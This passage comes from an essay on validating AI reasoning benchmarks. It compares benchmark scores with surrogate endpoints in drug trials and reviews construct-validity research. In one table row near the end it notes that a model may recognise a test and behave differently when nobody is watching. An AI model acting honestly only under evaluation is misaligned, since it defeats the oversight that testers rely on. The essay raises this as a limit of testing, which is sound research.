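| Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 6 | 18 | 29 |

An ordinary benchmark contains only valid problems, and both Opus models get perfect scores on those, but their scores differ on flawed problems. A test with only flawed problems would make GPT-6-Luna look better than it is, because the model rejects three quarters of them but also nearly half of the valid ones.

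Despite its low figure, Opus 5 can recognise at least some impossible beams. It calculated the limits precisely in separate questions, and some of its replies stated that the load exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as solved. Of 40 new impossible designs, it accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer and a single verdict, but rejected all 40 when asked only whether the load or speed was possible. Failing a flawed problem therefore doesn't show whether a model never checks for flaws or can detect the flaw but doesn't act on it.

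A success can also mislead if something other than the flaw itself gives the flawed problems away. In an earlier set of 30 pairs by Yang and Wang, the stated load or speed alone separated flawed from valid problems with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have identified the flawed problems by rejecting unusual numbers, without doing any mechanics. In the new set, the AUC was 0.48 to 0.57, close to guessing.

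### Freshly written problems

A model cannot recall the answer to a problem first written after its training ended. It can still use a shortcut that works on a whole family of problems, so testers also need to know what score a model would get using only such shortcuts.

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions for a very simple computer. They showed models a few inputs and outputs of a hidden program and asked for its output on a new input. With the full list, they could calculate exactly how probable each answer was, given the examples and a stated preference for short programs.

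They scored some simple rules on a smaller version of the task. After twelve examples, a rule that ignores the input and uses only how common each output is typically gave the right answer about a fifth of the probability that the exact calculation did. A rule that copies the output of the most similar input did thousands of times worse. The task therefore separates these shortcuts from proper inference.

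Language models answered up to 92% of the questions correctly. But in 45 of the 46 setups that revealed enough of a model's probabilities, the model's probabilities were further from the exact ones than those produced by pressing one of three keys at random. This is weaker evidence of bad reasoning than it sounds, because Ozelim and Zenil did not tell the models about the simple computer or the preference for short programs. A careful reasoner with other expectations would also differ from the exact probabilities.

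Fresh problems can also test whether an improvement carries over. On Yang and Wang's original 20 impossible beams, Opus 5 rejected 10 when it gave one verdict for the whole problem and 14 when it gave a verdict for each quantity. On the 40 new impossible designs, it rejected 19 with a single verdict and 20 with a verdict for each quantity.

### What a rating of the process adds

Testers can also rate how a model worked, hoping to learn something the result does not show. Yan and colleagues measured how much such ratings add in their study, described earlier, of AI agents that write tests for software bugs. The agents made 1,255 attempts at 158 tasks. Anyone running such agents already knows whether the submitted test runs and fails on the faulty code, and how much computation the attempt used, so a rating is useful only if it improves on predictions made from those facts.

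The researchers predicted success as measured by a sealed endpoint. The developers' real fix and an unrelated change to the code determine this endpoint, which is called sealed because neither the agents nor the judges saw them.

The table shows how well regressions predicted success in software repositories they had not been fitted to, with and without ratings from Qwen3-32B, the largest judge on the main scale. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

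| Information in the prediction | AUC without the rating | AUC with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| how the submitted test ran on the faulty code | 0.668 | 0.820 |
| also the computation used | 0.826 | 0.876 |
| also eight simple counts, such as files read | 0.827 | 0.847 |

The second row shows the 0.050 gain from the largest judge, mentioned earlier. Ratings from the four smaller judges made no detectable difference, adding at most 0.023.

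Yan and colleagues conclude that simple counts could provide most of this gain, because the gain falls to 0.020 in the third row. This conclusion fits their figures poorly, since the counts alone raised the AUC by only 0.001, and adding them to the rating lowered it from 0.876 to 0.847. The extra variables may have made the regressions fit the known repositories too closely.

The ratings were most useful where the visible outcome was least informative. They added 0.110 for the weakest agent but only 0.012 for the strongest. Among the 722 attempts whose tests failed on the faulty code, 42.0% of those rated above the median succeeded, compared with 17.2% of the rest. Overall, 28.8% succeeded, so the odds of success for attempts rated above the median were about 1.8 times the overall odds.

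However, the endpoint measures the quality of the product rather than the mechanism inside the model, and an agent could write a good test by imitating a familiar pattern. The judges may also have rated the product more than the work. Of their five ratings, specificity was the best single predictor, with an AUC of 0.753. Recovery, the only rating unrelated to how the researchers defined success, had an AUC of 0.517.

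### Why item-level results have to be public

These checks require a model's answers to individual problems, because total scores don't show how often it got both versions of a problem right. If a model gets 80% of the valid problems and 80% of their flawed versions right, it could have gotten both versions right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of the pairs.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that telling whether a gain reflects reasoning or a flaw in the test requires looking at individual items. They have started OpenEval, a public repository for item-level results. Outsiders can use such data to look for items that strong models miss more often than weak ones, since the reference answers to those items may be wrong. Total scores can also hide differences between benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found three pairs of benchmarks whose total scores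 rise and fall together, although two separate abilities explain the answers to individual items better than one does.

Researchers sometimes need the full outputs, not just the marks for each item. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines automatic scores that researchers validate against an easily computed label, such as a keyword match, taken from the same stretch of text. In one experiment, a score based on the first 50 characters of each response had an AUC 0.184 higher against such a label than against the correctness of the answers. With 120 characters or more, the gap was at most 0.045. To detect this problem, an outsider has to recompute the label from another part of the response, which was possible in only three of the eleven outside cases that Weon and Kang examined.

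Yan and colleagues released the records of all 1,255 attempts, so others can test whether overfitting explains their result with the counts. Publishing everything can weaken tests that depend on fresh problems, because published items can end up in training data. Designers of these tests may have to retire a set of problems before releasing it.

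## Objections to the medical comparison

Statisticians developed the rules for surrogate endpoints to judge drugs, and there are good reasons to doubt that those rules suit AI benchmarks. The most obvious reason is that a benchmark is a test, and psychologists have been studying how to justify conclusions from test scores since the 1950s.

### Educational testing already has rules

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what construct validity requires.

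In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl defined a construct, the trait a test is meant to measure, by its relations to other things. A theory of human abilities might predict that people who reason well also have good working memory, but that reasoning has little to do with emotional intelligence. If scores on a reasoning test follow that pattern, this is evidence that the test measures reasoning. Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions drawn from it, since one score can justify a modest conclusion but not an ambitious one. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores.

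Borsboom's account comes closest to addressing whether a score reflects what happens inside a model. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. The definition of sound internal reasoning avoids part of this difficulty because it does not assume a general reasoning faculty.

Testing theory also has a name for evidence about how people reach their answers, response-process evidence. The professional standards for educational and psychological tests list it as one of five kinds of evidence, along with the test's content, the internal structure of the answers, their relations to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Response-process evidence shows whether test-takers answer in the way the interpretation of the score assumes. Psychologists can collect it, for example,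 by asking people to think aloud.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) describes a case where further testing changed the meaning of a score. Researchers gave Llama 2 70B a series of tests about what other people know and think. It did poorly on most of them but beat both GPT-4 and human participants on a difficult one about tactless remarks. The model tended to answer that a character did not know something, whatever the story, and that happened to be the correct answer on this test. When the researchers added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust its answers.

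Evidence about how a model produced its answers can also show that a low score understates the model's ability to reason. "The Illusion of Thinking" attributed models' failures on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi to fundamental barriers to reasoning. A critic replied that some answers had hit a length limit, and that the study had counted it as a failure when models didn't solve impossible puzzles.

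Kane's approach, called argument-based validation, turns all this into a procedure. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt it to AI benchmarks:

1. State the conclusion to be drawn from the scores.
2. List the conditions under which the conclusion would follow.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

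Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs. Researchers treated falling error rates on it as general progress in image classification. But when another group rebuilt the test using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse, although their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that ImageNet is good evidence about which models classify images better, not about how often a model will be right on other images.

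*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar framework to GPQA, the multiple-choice science test that companies cite as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. The authors find reasonable support for claims about similar multiple-choice questions. On the claim about general reasoning, they note that nobody had compared GPQA with other explicit assessments of reasoning, and that the test may reward knowledge and memorisation.

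Few benchmark designers follow these rules closely. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. The standard for that evidence was low, because an argument that the tasks resembled real work could count. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out newer benchmarks and those published by companies.

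Unlike the medical rules for surrogate endpoints, these frameworks help people who design reasoning benchmarks decide what counts as reasoning and which problems represent it. A statistician planning a drug trial can usually take the meaning of "death" or "stroke" for granted. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K to be a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but ask for more clarity when people read it as a test of logical reasoning.

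The medical rules are stronger on the effects of interventions. Much of the evidence in testing comes from comparing different test-takers, which works poorly for language models because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the "abilities" extracted from benchmark scores with standard psychological methods often reflect model size instead. Scores for reasoning and working memory might then rise together, as the theory predicts, even if neither test measured what its name suggests. An analysis across many retrainings of one model avoids this problem because the model's size stays fixed.

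Medical researchers also have more experience with what happens when people trust the wrong substitute measure. The testing standards cover the consequences of using a score, but medicine has specific safeguards, such as confirmatory trials and the surrogate threshold effect.

The two sets of rules can be used together. Kane's second step is to state the conditions that a conclusion depends on. For the conclusion "this training improved the model's reasoning", one of those conditions is measurement invariance. Medicine's two-stage method can provide evidence for the third step.

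### Performance may be all that matters

Many AI users don't care how a model reaches its answers, as long as the answers are right. Salaudeen and colleagues draw on a version of this view from the testing experts Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen. On this view, if accuracy on olympiad problems reliably predicts accuracy on linear algebra, the olympiad test is valid for that purpose, even if nobody can say what ability it measures.

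In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a typed conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have listed all the sensible conversations of that length. At each turn, the machine finds one that begins like the conversation so far and types the next line. It would converse as well as an intelligent person, but Block argued that it would have the intelligence of a toaster. If he is right, good performance cannot guarantee an intelligent process, however long the test.

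Nobody could build Block's machine, though, which helps the case for judging models by performance. There are about $10^{40}$ ways to pick two 20-digit numbers. A table with a trillion entries would cover one pair in $10^{28}$, so a model that correctly adds even a few randomly chosen pairs is not looking up the sums. A tester can therefore rule out some unsound processes without examining the model's internals.

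Heuristics are harder to rule out, because a short rule can give the right answer to most problems in an enormous range. A rule that fails on 1 problem in 1,000 has a 37% chance of answering 1,000 random problems without a mistake ($0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$). If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ random problems, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about $3/n$, which may be low enough for some uses and not for others.

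| Use | Is broad testing enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| sorting customer emails | usually | testers can sample the real emails, and mistakes are cheap |
| writing proofs that a program checks | yes | the program checks every proof, not only a sample |
| warning of rare emergencies | no | a random sample contains too few of them |
| advising on questions nobody has answered | no | testers have no answers to compare with |
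| acting honestly when nobody is watching | no | the model may recognise the test |

In the last three cases, knowing how a model reaches its answers could help people predict what it will do in untested situations, but in the first two they can reasonably ignore the mechanism. The objection therefore succeeds for many everyday uses, but someone who accepts it can no longer claim that the score demonstrates reasoning.

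Even someone who cares only about results needs to measure the results that matter, and a benchmark may not measure them. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* reanalyses an experiment in which language models identified medical conditions from written cases. The models were right 95% of the time when given complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with descriptions written by patients, and to 64% when the information came out during a conversation. When members of the public used the models and gave the final answer themselves, only 34% were right, which was no better than people did without a model.

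The paper attributes the first 31 points of the fall to differences between the benchmark's questions and real ones, and says a better benchmark could address them. It attributes the other 30 to how people used the models' help, which only an experiment with people can measure. Inspecting the models' internal processes would not have revealed that part either. For a hospital, the true endpoint is what happens to patients, and a sound process inside the model is at most one step towards a good outcome.

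### There is no single standard of soundness

People who agree that the mechanism matters may still disagree about which mechanisms are sound. Different methods can solve the same problem, and people we call good reasoners routinely rely on heuristics. Freiesleben points out that researchers who relate reasoning to other abilities differently have different conceptions of reasoning.

Part of the disagreement disappears once researchers state the range of problems they mean. For example, the common belief that every year divisible by four is a leap year is true from 1901 to 2099. From 1800 to 2200, it fails for 1800, 1900, 2100 and 2200, because a year that ends a century is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The rule is therefore sound for the shorter period but not for the longer one, even though it would score 99% on a test of all 401 years.

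A critic could reply that any method can count as sound if researchers choose a narrow enough range. To prevent this, researchers should base the range on the intended use and state it before they see any results. The definition also requires a method to use the relations that make the answer right. Striking out shared digits fails this requirement even on the four fractions where it gives the right answer.

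Applying the second requirement sometimes takes judgement. A pupil who wants to know whether 4,713 is divisible by 3 can add its digits to get 15 and see that 15 is divisible by 3. This rule is sound for every whole number, though it looks as much like a trick as striking out digits does. Every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so a whole number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The rule is sound whether or not the pupil knows this. Someone who thinks reasoning requires understanding will find the definition too generous, but it is not meant to measure understanding.

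When a task can be solved by several sound methods, researchers may miss sound reasoning because they don't know all of them. Suppose a model solves 80% of problems soundly, and training moves half of those to another sound method that the researchers have not thought of. Measured soundness would fall from 80% to 40%, even though the model's reasoning had not got worse. Researchers can probably list the main methods for adding numbers or comparing lengths, but not for research-level mathematics, so for now the definition can be applied clearly mainly to simple tasks.

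The definition treats people and models alike, which weakens the point about human heuristics. Someone who says at a glance that 5 km is longer than 3 cm is reasoning soundly about lengths that differ greatly. The same person may notice that 110 cm and 1.2 m are close and convert them to the same unit. A heuristic combined with a reliable check on when to use it can be sound over the whole range of lengths. The smaller models described earlier were at fault because they seemed to keep relying on crude cues when the lengths were close.

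We still have a reason to ask for more evidence about a model's reasoning process than about that of a person with the same score. Decades of research show which abilities usually go together in people, so an employer can infer something about a candidate's memory from a high score on a reasoning test. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can score extremely high on reasoning but very low on working memory. The standard of soundness is the same for both, but a model's score is weaker evidence of its other abilities.

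Lin raises a different concern, that models produce answers by predicting words and not by the processes that psychological tests assume. This matters for a questionnaire about anxiety, because the word "anxiety" refers partly to a human process. It matters less for soundness, because training a network to predict answers does not determine which method it learns. For example, the small network that learned clock arithmetic was trained only to give the right answer, yet it learned an exact method.

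### The true endpoint is harder to measure than the surrogate

Investigators in a drug trial usually know which patients died, even when they are unsure what the surrogate means. With benchmarks, people mostly agree about which answers are right but disagree about what happened inside the model. Freiesleben describes interpretability results as often fragmentary and mostly limited to narrow topics, such as how a model represents Paris or does addition. Several explanations can also fit the same network equally well. Using such findings to validate a benchmark might therefore mean checking a reliable measure against an unreliable one.

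If an instrument for judging internal processes is unreliable, that limits how strongly any surrogate can correlate with it. Reliability is, roughly, the correlation between repeated measurements of the same thing, and Lin explains that a measurement's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. If the instrument had a reliability of 0.40, even a perfect surrogate would correlate with it at no more than $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$. Reaching the correlation of 0.85 that Germany's IQWiG asks for would require a reliability of at least 0.72, unless the researchers corrected for the instrument's errors.

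Doctors also have to evaluate tests for conditions that no existing test detects with certainty. In 1980, the statisticians Hui and Walter showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests by using both in two groups with different rates of disease. The same method could work with two instruments for judging a model's internal processes, if both are used on two versions of the model.

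The two instruments each label every answer sound or unsound, which gives four combinations of labels. The shares of the four add up to 1, so each version of the model gives three independent numbers, and two versions give six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each instrument, and the share of sound answers in each version. With as many equations as unknowns, researchers can solve for all six unknowns, provided both instruments do better than chance.

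The method assumes that the two instruments' errors are independent and that their error rates are the same for both versions of the model. The second assumption is measurement invariance, applied to the instruments instead of the benchmark. With only two instruments, researchers have no spare data to check either assumption. A third instrument would give them fourteen numbers for eight unknowns, enough to test whether the assumptions fit the data. The instruments would have to work in different ways, because three versions of the same interchange test would probably produce the same errors.

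Researchers can also test a finding about a model's internals by using it to predict what the model will do on new problems. For example, if some models compare lengths by crude cues, they should make particular mistakes on nearly equal lengths. If they do make those mistakes, the finding deserves more trust than one that only fits the problems the researchers started with.

Judgements about internal processes are still less certain than a count of deaths, but that uncertainty is not a reason to trust the score instead. If nobody can tell whether a model's processes are sound, then nobody has tested the claim that its high score shows sound reasoning.

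### The arrhythmia trial as a warning against mechanisms

The trial of encainide and flecainide seems to support the opposite of what interpretability researchers recommend. Patients died because doctors acted on a convincing account of how extra heartbeats lead to sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes how the philosophers Jeremy Howick and Bennett Holman disagree about what lesson to draw from the trial.

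Howick uses the case to argue that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when the mechanisms are complex and poorly understood. Randomised trials do not depend on such reasoning, and in many cases they are a better guide to what a treatment does. This seems to imply that AI researchers should test what models do and stop theorising about their internal workings.

Holman replies that this version leaves out how the medical profession came to rely on the mechanism. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the idea that extra beats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment to suppress the beats. The FDA and the drug companies then held a conference to decide whether approval trials could count extra beats instead of deaths. According to Holman, Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the conference, had support from several companies, chose mainly speakers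 who favoured counting extra beats, and repeatedly prevented critical discussion.

The FDA accepted the surrogate, although several of its members acknowledged that suppressing the beats did not guarantee a benefit. The companies later published the same studies in several journals and hired friendly researchers to teach seminars for doctors. Leefmann calls the result "manufactured certainty", because the experts seemed to agree on a question they were still disputing. If Holman is right, the case does not show that evidence about mechanisms is inferior, because a careful reading of that evidence would not have justified prescribing the drugs so widely.

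Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is correct, so the paper does not independently confirm it. Howick's and Holman's readings also conflict less than they first appear to. Howick is right that a trial counting deaths was needed to reveal the harm, and Holman offers a reason why so many patients received the drugs before anyone had run such a trial.

Howick's advice to measure the outcome directly supports looking inside the model. The doctors used the mechanism as a premise, from which they inferred that patients would live longer. Counting deaths tested that conclusion directly. Someone who claims that a model reasons soundly is making a claim about the mechanism itself, so the direct test is to examine the model's processes. Arguing that a model must be reasoning because the problems are new and hard is a plausible but indirect inference, like the doctors'.

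The warning applies again when someone uses the mechanism to predict something else. Suppose a developer shows that a model reasons soundly about drug doses and concludes that the model will make hospitals safer. Sound reasoning is now the surrogate, and patients' health is the true endpoint. Doctors might misread the model's advice or stop checking prescriptions themselves, and only a trial in hospitals would show whether they do.

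Holman's account of commercial influence carries over to AI more directly. AI companies choose which benchmark scores to announce and sometimes which harness to use. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite research showing that machine learning work increasingly relies on a few datasets, often from a few powerful institutions. Developers of the most capable closed models also control access to the models' internals. The companies that gain most when people take a high score as a sign of sound reasoning therefore have great influence over the evidence about both the surrogate (the score) and the true endpoint (the reasoning).

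As a safeguard, people outside the companies could choose the benchmark and the test of internal processes before anyone sees the results. The group should include researchers who doubt that the two are related, and it should publish their objections along with its decision.
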